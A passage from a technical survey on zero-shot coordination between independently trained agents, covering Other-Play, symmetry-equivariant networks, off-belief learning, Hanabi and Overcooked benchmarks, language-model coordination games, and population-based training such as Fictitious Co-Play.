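In another game from Treutlein and colleagues, none of the policies that tie-breaking can choose from is sensible. One player has an extra task in the final round, which distinguishes the two players. The best Other-Play policies use this difference to decide who switches levers after a mismatch, but nothing about the extra task suggests whether the player who has it should switch or stay. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both players to choose at random after a mismatch. Other-Play never learns to do this because it scores less under the objective.

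They propose a different problem, in which designers may share high-level ideas but no random seeds, parameters or code. For example, designers could share the idea "repeat what worked" but not a particular random network. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested part of this by writing 22 versions of an Other-Play program that differed in network type, learning-rate schedule and other coding details. They trained eight policies with each version and discarded 11 versions whose policies did poorly even in self-play. On Yokai, a cooperative benchmark game, separately trained policies from the same version averaged 4.89 points together, and policies from different versions averaged 4.85. Coding details therefore seem to matter little, at least in this game. But a single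 team wrote all the versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether independent teams would understand the idea in the same way.

### When labels help

People often coordinate using the labels that Other-Play ignores. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where two friends who have lost each other in New York City should go to meet. The payoff is the same wherever they meet, but both friends know the city, and a famous landmark may stand out to both. Such a solution is called a focal point. The odd lever stands out because of its payoff, so even strangers with no shared background can find it.

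Language models receive their games as text, so they have labels they can use. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these labels help them coordinate. In one of its games, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal by leaving a light on or off, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Alice can also end the game, which earns 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess, which earns 0.5.

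"Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" both earn 10 points if the partner shares the convention and lose 10 otherwise. Removing the wall guarantees 5, so it corresponds to the odd lever. Many models still used the light. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that neither meaning was inherently better, then chose "on means cat" as the usual one. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on means dog" the natural convention. Pairs of different models averaged well below 5 points.

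The models were also inconsistent in what they treated as natural. When GPT-5.2 was told that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in only about 5% of games, down from about 75%. In the rest it turned the light on for both animals, so the signal carried no information. Renaming the signals "red" and "blue", or translating the game into German, also changed how several models played, although the payoffs were the same. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often. Newer models are not consistently better, since GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

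In another of these games, a label favored one option and the payoffs favored a different one, and the agents did not consistently choose either. A label is useful only if both players expect it to take priority. Hayler and colleagues therefore gave the agents a shared text with general principles of coordination. With this text, pairs in the cat-and-dog game consistently took the guaranteed 5 points. The text serves the same purpose as the learning rule that designers agree on in Other-Play.

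Some games have neither a payoff that differs from the rest nor a meaningful label. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which two agents must pick the same one of five cards. Each sees the colours and positions in a different order. Other-Play prevents conventions such as "always pick green", but leaves the agents with five equivalent cards and no way to choose among them.

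Benintendi and colleagues' method shows each agent which parts of the scene its partner's network attended to a moment earlier, and trains it to attend to the cards its partner will attend to next. A pair can converge on one card over seven steps of deliberation, much as two people might follow each other's gaze. The method had the highest cross-play scores of those tested, in this game and in two more complex ones. However, it requires partners that reveal their attention in a readable form, so designers would also have to agree on that form.

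### Building symmetry into the network

Other-Play rewards agents for treating equivalent situations alike, but training may not fully achieve this. A policy is equivariant if φ(π) = π for every symmetry φ, which means that relabelling the situation relabels the response in the same way. In the lever game, an equivariant policy must give all nine ordinary levers the same probability, and the best such policy pulls the odd lever.

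Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, enforce this property directly. They replace a network ψ with

S(ψ)(x) = (1/|G|) × Σ g⁻¹ψ(g(x)),

where the sum runs over a set G of symmetries. In other words, they run the network on each relabelled version of the situation x, translate each output back to the original labels, and average the results. The set must be a group, meaning that it contains the inverse of each symmetry and the combination of any two. The result is then exactly equivariant under G, whatever the original network had learned.

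Averaging over symmetries works on networks that have already been trained. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, any reordering of the five card colours is a symmetry, so there are 120 of them. Averaging over only ten raised the mean cross-play score of all four types of agent tested. Other-Play agents improved from 15.32 to 16.48 out of 25, so their training had not made them fully equivariant.

Averaging cannot make up for a bad choice of convention, though. If an agent always pulls lever 1, averaging its policy over all the symmetries of the lever game produces an agent that picks among the nine ordinary levers at random and still earns 1/9. Muglich and colleagues warn that a policy that behaves very differently under each relabelling can become almost random once averaged.

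### Doing without a list of symmetries

All these methods need to know the symmetries in advance. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) get equivariant policies without this knowledge by making a standard training bonus for unpredictable actions much larger than usual. They prove that with a large enough bonus, a learner that stores its policy as a table and follows the exact gradient reaches the same equivariant policy from every starting point. After training, they remove the randomness by having each agent take its most probable action. In Hanabi, raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 lifted an ordinary algorithm's two-player cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45.

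The bonus can also rule out good policies that depend on precise play. In Forkel and colleagues' version of the cat-and-dog game, when Alice loses 3 points for showing Bob the animal, the method learns to show it, a solution worth 7 points. When she loses 8 points, showing the animal is still the best equivariant solution, worth 2 points, but Alice learns to quit for 1 point instead. A bonus large enough to prevent arbitrary signals makes Bob's guesses too random for Alice to risk losing 8 points.

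Another option is to learn the relabellings. In *Expected Return Symmetries*, Muglich, Forkel and colleagues (2025) first consider which relabellings Other-Play should include. Other-Play is ordinary self-play if it includes only the relabelling that changes nothing. If it includes every possible relabelling, most of the imagined partners play badly, and the agent learns a best response to a random player.

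Their compromise is the set of relabellings that turn the best self-play policies into other equally good ones. These relabellings need not preserve the rules of the game. Suppose two matching choices lead to the same total reward by different routes. Swapping them changes what happens along the way, so the swap is not a symmetry in the original sense, but it turns one optimal convention into the other.

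Each designer finds these relabellings by training a set of self-play policies and searching for changes of labels that keep the policies' returns high. Other-Play then uses the learned relabellings in place of the known symmetries. In Hanabi, 11 learned relabellings gave a cross-play score of 21.64, compared with 8.61 for Other-Play with all 120 colour symmetries.

The results from OvercookedV2, a simulated kitchen, are much less convincing. Cross-play scores rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play scores fell from 162 to 28. The gap narrowed mostly because the agents got worse at playing with their own partners. The method also fails in the two-round game with two levers, because the relabellings it can learn do not turn "repeat" into "switch" either.

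### Multiplying conventions instead of avoiding them

An agent that joins an existing team may have teammates who follow arbitrary conventions. Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, use symmetries to prepare the agent for more of these conventions. If all the training partners keep left, for instance, mirroring the road produces partners who keep right. The method relabels only the learning agent's view, which has the same effect as relabelling its teammates and requires no access to their internal workings.

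Hammond and colleagues tested this on ten equal levers over two rounds, with each player seeing the other's first choice before the second round. The training population had five partners, each of which always pulled a different lever. An agent trained without relabelling learned to copy its partner in the second round, but only for those five levers. It scored 1.2 points in training and 0.6 in a test with partners for all ten levers. With relabelling, the agent encountered every lever in training and scored 1.1 in the test, with 0.1 from chance matches in the first round and 1 from copying in the second.

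The benefit of relabelling depends on how much the training partners rely on arbitrary conventions. Hammond and colleagues measure this reliance by relabelling one member of each pair and averaging the absolute change in the pair's score. In Hanabi, relabelling a group of six self-play partners raised the agent's score with unseen partners from the same population from 13.09 to 15.40. Relabelling made no significant difference with Other-Play partners, which mostly treat the colours alike.

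Training with relabelled partners can also hurt coordination. Agents trained this way gave fewer hints about colour because they could not predict how a partner would react. They therefore did worse with a population trained by off-belief learning, a method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions, because agents in that population often need to know a card's colour before they play it.

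## Hanabi: hints whose meaning only the training partner knows

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The players build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. They score a point for each card they add, so a perfect score is 25.

In the two-player version, which most of the research uses, each player holds five cards. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. If a played card does not fit on a stack, the team loses one of its three lives, and the game ends when none are left. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out all the matching cards in the partner's hand, for example "your second and fourth cards are blue". Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and each discard recovers one.

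Because hints are scarce, good players read more into them than their literal content. When someone spends a token to point out a single card, they assume by convention that the card is probably worth playing.

When a team loses its last life, most researchers score the game as zero, though some let the team keep its points. Under the stricter rule, three misunderstandings can reduce an otherwise good game's score to zero.

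### How an accident becomes a code

Agents trained in self-play often develop stranger conventions. Yu, Qiu and colleagues give the example of a "blue" hint that means the partner should play the leftmost card (*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, 2023).

A simplified turn shows how training can produce such a code. Suppose the receiver's leftmost card is playable half the time. The sender can see the card and must hint either "blue" or "red". Both hints point to other cards and reveal nothing useful about the leftmost one. The receiver then either plays the leftmost card or leaves it alone. Playing it gains 1 point if it is playable and loses 1 point if it is not, and leaving it alone scores 0.

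Let x be the probability that the sender hints "blue" when the card is playable, minus the probability that it does so when the card is unplayable. Let y be the probability that the receiver plays the card after "blue", minus the probability that it does so after "red". The receiver is then more likely to play a playable card than an unplayable one by exactly xy, and the expected return is

J = ½xy.

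At the start of training both players act almost at random, so x and y are close to zero. Suppose the sender happens to hint "blue" for 51% of playable cards and 49% of unplayable ones, so x = 0.02. The receiver then gets slightly more reward by playing the card after "blue" than after "red", so training raises y. Once y is positive, the sender gets more reward by hinting "blue" for playable cards, so training raises x. Each player's change strengthens the other's incentive, until x = y = 1 and "blue" always means "play your leftmost card".

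If x had started at −0.02 and y at zero, "red" would have acquired that meaning instead. Both codes score ½ on average, the maximum possible here. But if a sender trained on the first code is paired with a receiver trained on the second, then x = 1, y = −1 and J = −½. The receiver plays the card exactly when it does not fit, which is worse than ignoring the hints.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) also attributes the conventions of self-play to agents adapting to random biases in their partners' behaviour. The real game allows many more such conventions. A player can give ten possible hints, and the partner has ten possible responses, which are to play or discard any of five cards. That makes ten billion ways to assign a response to every hint, although many would be useless.

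### Twelve models that could not play together

In the 2020 paper that introduced Other-Play, Hu and colleagues measured the harm from these private conventions. They compared four versions of the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the best learning method for Hanabi in self-play. The first was SAD alone, as a baseline. The second added Other-Play, which in Hanabi means shuffling the colours differently for each player during training. The third instead added an auxiliary task, predicting whether each of the agent's own cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown. The fourth added both Other-Play and the auxiliary task.

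For each method they trained 12 models, using four network designs and three random seeds per design. Every pairing played 10,000 games.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD + both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

SAD agents from separate training runs are almost useless as partners for each other, but self-play scores don't reveal this because they hardly differ between runs. In one such pair, the first agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner read the same hint as "play your second card".

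The auxiliary task helped more than Other-Play did, although its designers had added it to improve play in general. Hu and colleagues think this is because the task encourages agents to act on what they can infer about their cards.

Shuffling the colours removes codes that depend on which colour a player names, but not codes that treat all colours alike. One Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", and it was the worst partner for the agent with the best cross-play score. Agents like this lower the average, and without the worst of the 12, the Other-Play score rises from 15.32 to 18.28.

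Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with the best agent that combined Other-Play and the auxiliary task, and one with a leading self-play agent, in random order and without being told anything about either agent. To reduce the effect of luck, the researchers used each deck twice, once with each agent and with a different person each time.

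People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. These averages include points from teams that lost their last life, so they would be lower under the stricter scoring.

The self-play agent in this test averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so it was not one of the SAD models that did very badly with unfamiliar partners. People still did badly with it. An earlier hand-coded agent, designed to play well with people, had averaged about 15 points with human partners, roughly the same as the Other-Play agent.

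The benefit of Other-Play also depends on the setup. Yu and colleagues trained ten models per method and found that Other-Play lowered average cross-play scores for all three algorithms they tried. Their SAD models scored 14.12 without it and 11.35 with it, though the standard errors are close to one point, so the drop may be partly noise. An even larger gap separates their 14.12 baseline from the 2.52 that Hu and colleagues reported for SAD, likely in part because Hu and colleagues deliberately mixed network designs. Settings that look like technical details can matter as much as a method built for coordination, as Forkel and colleagues' results with a larger training bonus for unpredictable actions also showed.

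### Off-belief learning

In the simplified turn, the code could grow only because the receiver learned from its partner's habits in choosing hints. Off-belief learning, which several of the Other-Play researchers developed, removes this source of information. It trains a policy π₁ with the help of a second, fixed policy π₀:

1. At the first level, π₀ chooses at random among the legal actions.
2. The agent works out what the hidden cards might be as if π₀ had taken all the past actions. The probability of a set of cards is proportional to P(cards) × P(history | cards, π₀).
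3. The agent draws a possible set of hidden cards from this distribution and tries an action in the resulting imaginary game. From then on, the players follow π₁, the policy in training.
4. Training makes the actions with the highest returns in these imaginary games more likely under π₁.

Since π₀ picks its hints at random, the choice of hint carries almost no information. The receiver is left with the hint's literal content, which rules out any hand that contradicts it. In the simplified turn, the leftmost card is therefore still playable with probability ½ after "blue", whatever the real sender's habits. Playing it has an expected value of ½ × 1 − ½ × 1 = 0 after either hint, so the receiver has no reason to raise y and the accident does not become a convention.

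A hint that literally identifies a playable card remains useful. At the start of the game, every 1 fits on a stack, so a receiver who is told that a card is a 1 can play it without guessing why the sender chose that hint. The sender benefits too, because step 3 assumes that the partner will respond sensibly from then on.

The same reasoning solves the cat-and-dog game. If Bob saw the light, he would still consider both animals equally likely, so he would decline to guess and the pair would earn only 0.5. Alice therefore removes the wall, which guarantees 5.

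*Off-Belief Learning* proves that a given π₀ leads to a single policy, so separate training runs should play the same way. In Hanabi, first-level agents scored 20.92, about three points less than SAD agents score with their own partners. Giving up all conventions, including useful ones such as "a card I point out is probably playable", lowers the score by roughly that much.

Further levels of training, each using the previous level's policy as π₀, recover most of the loss. A second-level agent interprets a hint as if a first-level player had given it. First-level players tend to point out cards that their partner can use, so the hint is evidence that a card is playable even when its literal content does not prove it. The score reached 24.10 by the fourth level. Separate runs can arrive at the same conventions because the conventions develop from the literal content of the hints instead of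 random starting values.

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures how much the levels differ. For every card played, it calculates the probability that the card will fail, given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. In one of the paper's examples, a card has eight equally likely possibilities, three of them playable, so the literal probability of failure is 5/8. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. With a fair shuffle and enough games, the gap is zero if the partner's choice of hints conveys nothing beyond their literal content.

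Across five levels of off-belief learning, the gap between literal failure probability and actual failure rate rose from 1.6 to 21.7 percentage points. First-level agents played cards with an average literal failure probability of 7.8%, which implies an actual failure rate of about 6%. At the highest level, the literal probability was 24.1%, which implies an actual rate of about 2%. The higher-level agents played cards that looked riskier but failed less often, because they were using more than the literal content of the hints.

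Every level still has a drawback, because the agent interprets past actions as if π₀ had chosen them rather than its actual partner. Hayler and colleagues point out that an agent that treats past actions as random will discard any convention the two players establish during the game. They still prefer this failing to relying on arbitrary conventions.

Another weakness is that the neural network used in practice to estimate the hidden cards in step 2 faces situations unlike those in its training data, as Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *Off-Team Learning*. The policy itself has the same problem when it plays with unfamiliar partners. They propose two methods to address it.

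### Do the agents agree only with their own kind?

Perfect cross-play between agents from one method doesn't show that they can coordinate with other partners. If a programmer wrote "blue means play your leftmost card" into the training method, all its agents would understand a blue hint, but no other partner would know what it meant.

*Any-Play* (Lucas and Allen, 2022) therefore distinguishes two kinds of cross-play. The usual kind pairs agents from separate runs of the same algorithm. Cross-play between algorithms pairs each agent with agents from all the other algorithms in a pool. The paper also reports scores on a harder test, where the partners come only from three algorithms that were not designed to play with strangers.

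Their pool contained 128 models from nine algorithms, and each pairing played 2,500 games. These are the results for six of the algorithms:

| Algorithm | Self-play | Cross-play, same algorithm | Cross-play, other algorithms | Cross-play, self-play algorithms only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
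| SAD + auxiliary task + Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD + auxiliary task + Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Agents trained with off-belief learning score highest when paired with other agents trained by the same algorithm, but lowest when paired with agents trained by different algorithms. Adding Other-Play to the auxiliary task raises the same-algorithm score by more than four points but doesn't change the score with other algorithms. Across all nine algorithms, the two scores are only weakly correlated (0.24).

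Any-Play, Lucas and Allen's own method, trains two agents with different roles. At the start of each game, the first agent receives a random number z, which its partner cannot see. The partner tries to work out z from the way the first agent plays. Both agents earn the usual game reward plus a bonus that grows with the probability the partner assigns to the correct number:

reward = game reward + λ log q(z | observations),

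where q is the partner's estimate and λ sets the weight of the bonus. To earn it, the first agent has to develop a recognisably different style of play for each value of z, while still scoring well. The partner learns to cooperate with all of these styles, and only the partner takes part in the tests. In Hanabi, Lucas and Allen used 16 or 64 values of z, depending on the network.

Any-Play scores highest when paired with other algorithms, but its lead is about one point, and its score of 14.2 is far from the maximum of 25. It also gives up some self-play performance. In the cat-and-dog game, its success depended on the number of values of z. With four values, all ten training runs learned to remove the wall, because signalling z used up all four of Alice's possible actions and left none to signal the animal. With two, three, five or six values, some pairs still failed.

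Lucas and Allen acknowledge that the scores depend heavily on which algorithms are in the pool. Of the 104 models they took from earlier work, 74 used SAD and only five used off-belief learning. A low score for off-belief learning therefore mainly shows that its agents play poorly with SAD agents and related agents, many of which follow private codes. It does not show that the method fails at its original purpose, because strict zero-shot coordination assumes that both designers use the same method.

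Still, the result has held up with a different set of partners. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games*, Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) paired agents with 40 models from four self-play algorithms. Off-belief learning averaged 23.80 with partners trained the same way and 3.80 with the self-play models. The researchers' method, ScaPT, which trains an agent with a varied population of partners that share most of one network, averaged 20.77 with partners trained the same way and 15.95 with the self-play models. An older population method scored within a third of a point of ScaPT with the self-play models, and the standard errors are about three points, so the ranking of these two methods is uncertain.

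Yu and colleagues measured how often an agent's training partner and its test partner would choose the same action in the same situation, across 900 pairings of models from three self-play algorithms. Cross-play scores rose almost linearly with this similarity, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91.

Training can make an agent less dependent on the partner it trained with. Yu and colleagues replaced 20% of the partner's actions with random ones during the last fifth of training, which raised cross-play scores with other algorithms by about one to two points.

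### People as partners

People may dislike an agent even if it has high cross-play scores. Lucas and Allen cite experiments by Siu and colleagues (2021) in which people played Hanabi with a learned agent that had one of the best cross-play scores of its time, and with a rule-based agent not optimised for cross-play. People reacted strongly against the learned agent and much preferred the rule-based one, although, according to Fukushima and colleagues, the scores with the two agents were similar.

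In *Teaching AI to be more collaborative with humans*, Hu, Wu and Foerster report, without giving figures, that many Hanabi players found agents trained with off-belief learning more intuitive than earlier ones.

Playing with strangers is difficult for people too. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two agents trained on human data to experts who had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. The agents and experts played under random usernames with a range of unfamiliar partners, and the agents paused before moving to help hide that they were agents. Both agents outscored the experts overall. The experts did clearly better than the agents when partnered with other experts, while the agents tended to do better with less experienced players. The groups were small, so the standard errors are large.

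Tests with people are slow and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević and colleagues built artificial players to stand in for people in their Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (2025). They first trained networks to imitate the moves in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, a website where people play Hanabi. After training by imitation alone, the two-player networks scored zero in 11% to 18% of games when they played with themselves. The researchers therefore continued training with rewards, plus a penalty for moving too far from the imitated behaviour. The resulting "human proxies" scored zero in at most 0.1% of two-player games and still predicted people's moves in unseen games 63% of the time.

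Anyone can enter an agent in the challenge, which gives it 1,000 games with the proxies. The proxies themselves stay on a server so that nobody can train against them. Entrants can train on 3,079 human games that the researchers released. The first two-player results were:

| Method | Human games used in training | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 | 22 |
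| Best response to an imitation of people | released games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play (trains with a partner population) | none | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 | 19 |
| Ordinary self-play | none | 10.16 | 14 |
| Imitation alone | released games | 2.12 | 0 |

The proxies score 22.76 with each other, so off-belief learning comes within two points of that score without human data. The same method scored 1.0 with self-play agents in Lucas and Allen's tests. The results are compatible if human conventions, like those of off-belief learning, mostly build on the literal content of hints. A low score with self-play agents is then weak evidence of how an agent will do with people. Other-Play's median is far above its mean, which suggests that it usually cooperated well but lost all its lives in many of the other games.

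There are two reasons for caution. First, all the recorded games follow the H-Group conventions, a collection of strategies that the website's players learn and combine, so the proxies represent a community of enthusiasts. Second, Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the proxies with actual people. The three-player results leave out off-belief learning because no trained model was available.

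Fukushima and colleagues' data show how much an agent would miss if it took human hints literally. In 425 games from hanab.live, the convention gap was 26.2 percentage points. The cards people played failed 5.3% of the time, while always playing the card that was safest by literal content would have failed 15.6% of the time. These players belong to the same community, so the gap is probably smaller among casual players.

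The same study reanalysed games between people and three older hand-coded agents. Two of them, Full and Intentional, choose a hint by considering what the person will take it to mean. The third, Outer, gives informative hints without doing so. Based on the literal information in the hints, the cards people played should have failed 38% to 41% of the time with all three agents. The actual failure rate was 34.4% with Outer and as low as 14.4% with the other two. Two participants supplied more than half of these plays, but the difference also appeared when the researchers compared games by the same person. A lower failure rate than expected does not prove that the players shared a convention, because a partner who tends to point out playable cards would produce the same result.

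Language models have some knowledge of human conventions, but this does not reliably help. In the 2025 challenge, DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, averaged 5.43 points with the two-player proxies, and 9.91 when its instructions described the H-Group conventions. Each average comes from only 100 games. In 2026, Hayler and colleagues tested newer models on a smaller version of Hanabi and found that most failures came from mismatched assumptions about conventions. Often the model receiving a hint interpreted it using the "Good Touch Principle", a rule that players should only point out cards that will eventually be played, but the model giving the hint had not followed that rule.

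## Overcooked: training one agent with many partners

In Hanabi, teams fail when a player misreads a hint, but two cooks who share a kitchen can fail without exchanging any messages, by getting in each other's way. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked to study this problem in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The simplified game is now one of the most popular tests of cooperation with unfamiliar partners.

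Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it. A standard game lasts 400 steps, or about a minute with a human player, and nothing in the kitchen is hidden from either cook. Most studies use the same five layouts:

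- **Cramped Room:** both cooks work in one small room, where they easily collide.
- **Asymmetric Advantages:** each cook has a separate room. One is close to the onions and the other is close to the delivery counter.
- **Coordination Ring:** the cooks share a narrow loop around a central counter.
- **Forced Coordination:** one cook has the onions and plates, and the other has the pots and the delivery counter, so neither can serve a soup alone.
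- **Counter Circuit:** the cooks share a longer loop. They can carry onions around it, but passing them across the counter is faster.

Coordination Ring has the simplest pair of incompatible routines. The cooks can follow each other around the loop clockwise or anticlockwise, and both directions work equally well. But if they walk in opposite directions, they meet and block each other.

### Training with a model of a person

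Carroll and colleagues asked why self-play, which had produced strong players of competitive games, might fail in cooperative ones. They argue that the two kinds of games differ in what happens when the other player makes a mistake. In one of their competitive examples, a program would score 3 points against a perfect opponent but scores 7 when the opponent errs. In the cooperative counterpart, the program would score 8 points with a perfect partner but scores only 1 when the partner errs.

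To train an agent that expects human behaviour, Carroll et al. (2019) recorded about 16 games between people on each layout and divided them into two sets. They trained a separate network on each set to imitate the players. A new agent trained with the first network as its partner. The second network, called the "human proxy", was used only as a test partner.

Self-play agents and agents from a population of three that had learned by playing with each other did far worse with the human proxy than with their own partners. The agent trained with the model that imitated people did much better with the proxy than either.

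Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall. It did better than the other two agents on three layouts and about as well as the better of them on the remaining two. Its advantage was smaller than when the agents played with the proxy, perhaps because people learned to work around the other agents' habits.

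The result also depends somewhat on the researchers' decision to exclude 41 games in which the person did nothing, stopped early or seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. When they included these games, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

The self-play agents had rigid habits. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only the top pot and waited for soup from it while their human partner was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, they usually relied on traffic flowing in one direction for each part of the task, and kept colliding with their partner until the partner gave way.

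These failures look like clashing conventions, but Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation. The imitation of a person behaves more erratically than a fully trained agent, so training with it exposes the learner to a wider range of situations. This might make the learner more robust even if the imitation doesn't resemble a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because a planning program that can calculate what to do from any situation also did poorly with the proxy. But they conceded that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

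### Fictitious Co-Play

Collecting human games is expensive, so later researchers looked for ways to do without them. Most of their methods have two stages. The first trains a partner population π₁, …, πₙ. The second trains a generalist agent π to maximise its average return across that population:

(1/n) × [J(π, π₁) + … + J(π, πₙ)].

The partner stays the same throughout a game, so the agent can watch it and adapt. Suppose half the partners walk clockwise in Coordination Ring and half walk anticlockwise. An agent that always walks clockwise clashes with its partner in half its games. An agent that waits to see which way its partner goes loses a few steps but can work with both kinds of partner.

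The best-known version of this recipe is Fictitious Co-Play, which Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. It works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents separately in self-play, each with a different random seed. They may settle on different conventions.
2. Keep three versions of each agent: the untrained network, the version that earned about half the final reward, and the finished agent. This gives 96 partners at no extra training cost.
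3. Freeze all 96, so that they no longer learn. Draw one at random for each game and train a new agent with it. Because the partners cannot adapt, the new agent has to.

The early versions stand in for partners with little skill. A finished agent reliably does its share of the work, so an agent that trains only with finished partners never has to cope with one that stands in the way or leaves a job undone. Strouse and colleagues measured how much this matters by changing the training population. The table gives average deliveries per game across the five layouts:

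| Training population | With human proxy | With unfamiliar self-play agents of varied skill | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished agents only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Finished agents only, varied network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| All three versions | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| All three versions, varied network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Including the early versions more than doubled the score with the human proxy. The number of training runs mattered less. With all three versions, four runs gave 8.4 deliveries, 32 gave 10.6, and 128 gave 10.8. Four runs with early versions did much better than 32 without them, even though 32 runs had more chances to produce rival conventions. This suggests that the agent benefits mainly from practice with clumsy or unusual partners.

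Strouse and colleagues tested the agents with 114 people, who each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents and earned 10 cents per dish. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent made more deliveries than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population that learned together, or an agent trained with an imitation of people. The Fictitious Co-Play agent did at least as well as the others on each layout.

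After every second game, participants compared their last two partners. They preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each alternative, although only narrowly to the agent trained on human data (p = 0.047). The agent trained on human data learned from about a third less data per layout than Carroll and colleagues had used, so the comparison does not show that human data is useless.

The agents' movements help explain the scores. The Fictitious Co-Play agent moved more than the other agents on every layout except Forced Coordination, which suggests it got stuck less often. It also used both pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

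A population trained only for reward can still lack behaviors that people prefer. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, where a person wants to make tomato soup although onion soup is the better strategy. The Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored the person's plan and added onions, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had learned different ways to score well, but none of them preferred tomatoes.

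### Choosing more useful partners

Random seeds may not produce much variety, so Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward it directly. They train the population with

reward = game reward − α log π̄(a | s),

where π̄(a | s) is the average probability that the population's members choose action a in situation s, and α sets the weight of the bonus. The rarer an action is in the population, the larger its bonus. If four of five agents turn clockwise at some point in the ring and the fifth turns anticlockwise, the clockwise turn earns a bonus of 0.22α and the anticlockwise turn earns 1.61α.

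However, the bonus does not distinguish between agents that follow different routines and agents that behave randomly. A population in which every agent tosses a coin to choose its direction earns the same average bonus as one divided evenly between clockwise and anticlockwise walkers. In practice, the bonus seems to produce both variety and randomness. Zhao and colleagues describe populations with more varied routines, but also an agent that drops an onion in a random spot.

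The method also changes the second stage. An agent that maximises its average return can neglect a difficult partner and still score well. If nine partners walk clockwise and one walks anticlockwise, always walking clockwise works in 90% of games. The method therefore ranks the partners by how badly the agent does with them and draws the difficult ones more often. If the probability of drawing a partner is proportional to its rank, the hardest of five partners appears in a third of the games and the easiest in a fifteenth.

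With the human proxy, this method outscored Fictitious Co-Play on all five layouts, using a population of five while Fictitious Co-Play used ten. It also had the highest average score with real people, about the same as two people playing together. But Strouse and colleagues had used 32 training runs for Fictitious Co-Play after finding that smaller populations did worse, so it would probably have scored higher here with a larger population.

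Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination*, found a remaining weakness in the maximum-entropy method. They compared how well each saved version of an agent scored with different partners. If training steadily improves the agent's ability to cooperate, most earlier versions should score highest with the newest one. The average reward kept rising, but after a while many versions scored higher with an earlier partner than with the newest.

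Their framework, COLE, builds a population one policy at a time. It tests every pairing, finds the policies that are hardest to work with, trains the next policy mainly with those, and adds it to the population. Training only with difficult partners sometimes hurt performance with skilled ones, so the researchers settled on a one-to-three ratio of self-play to training with difficult partners.

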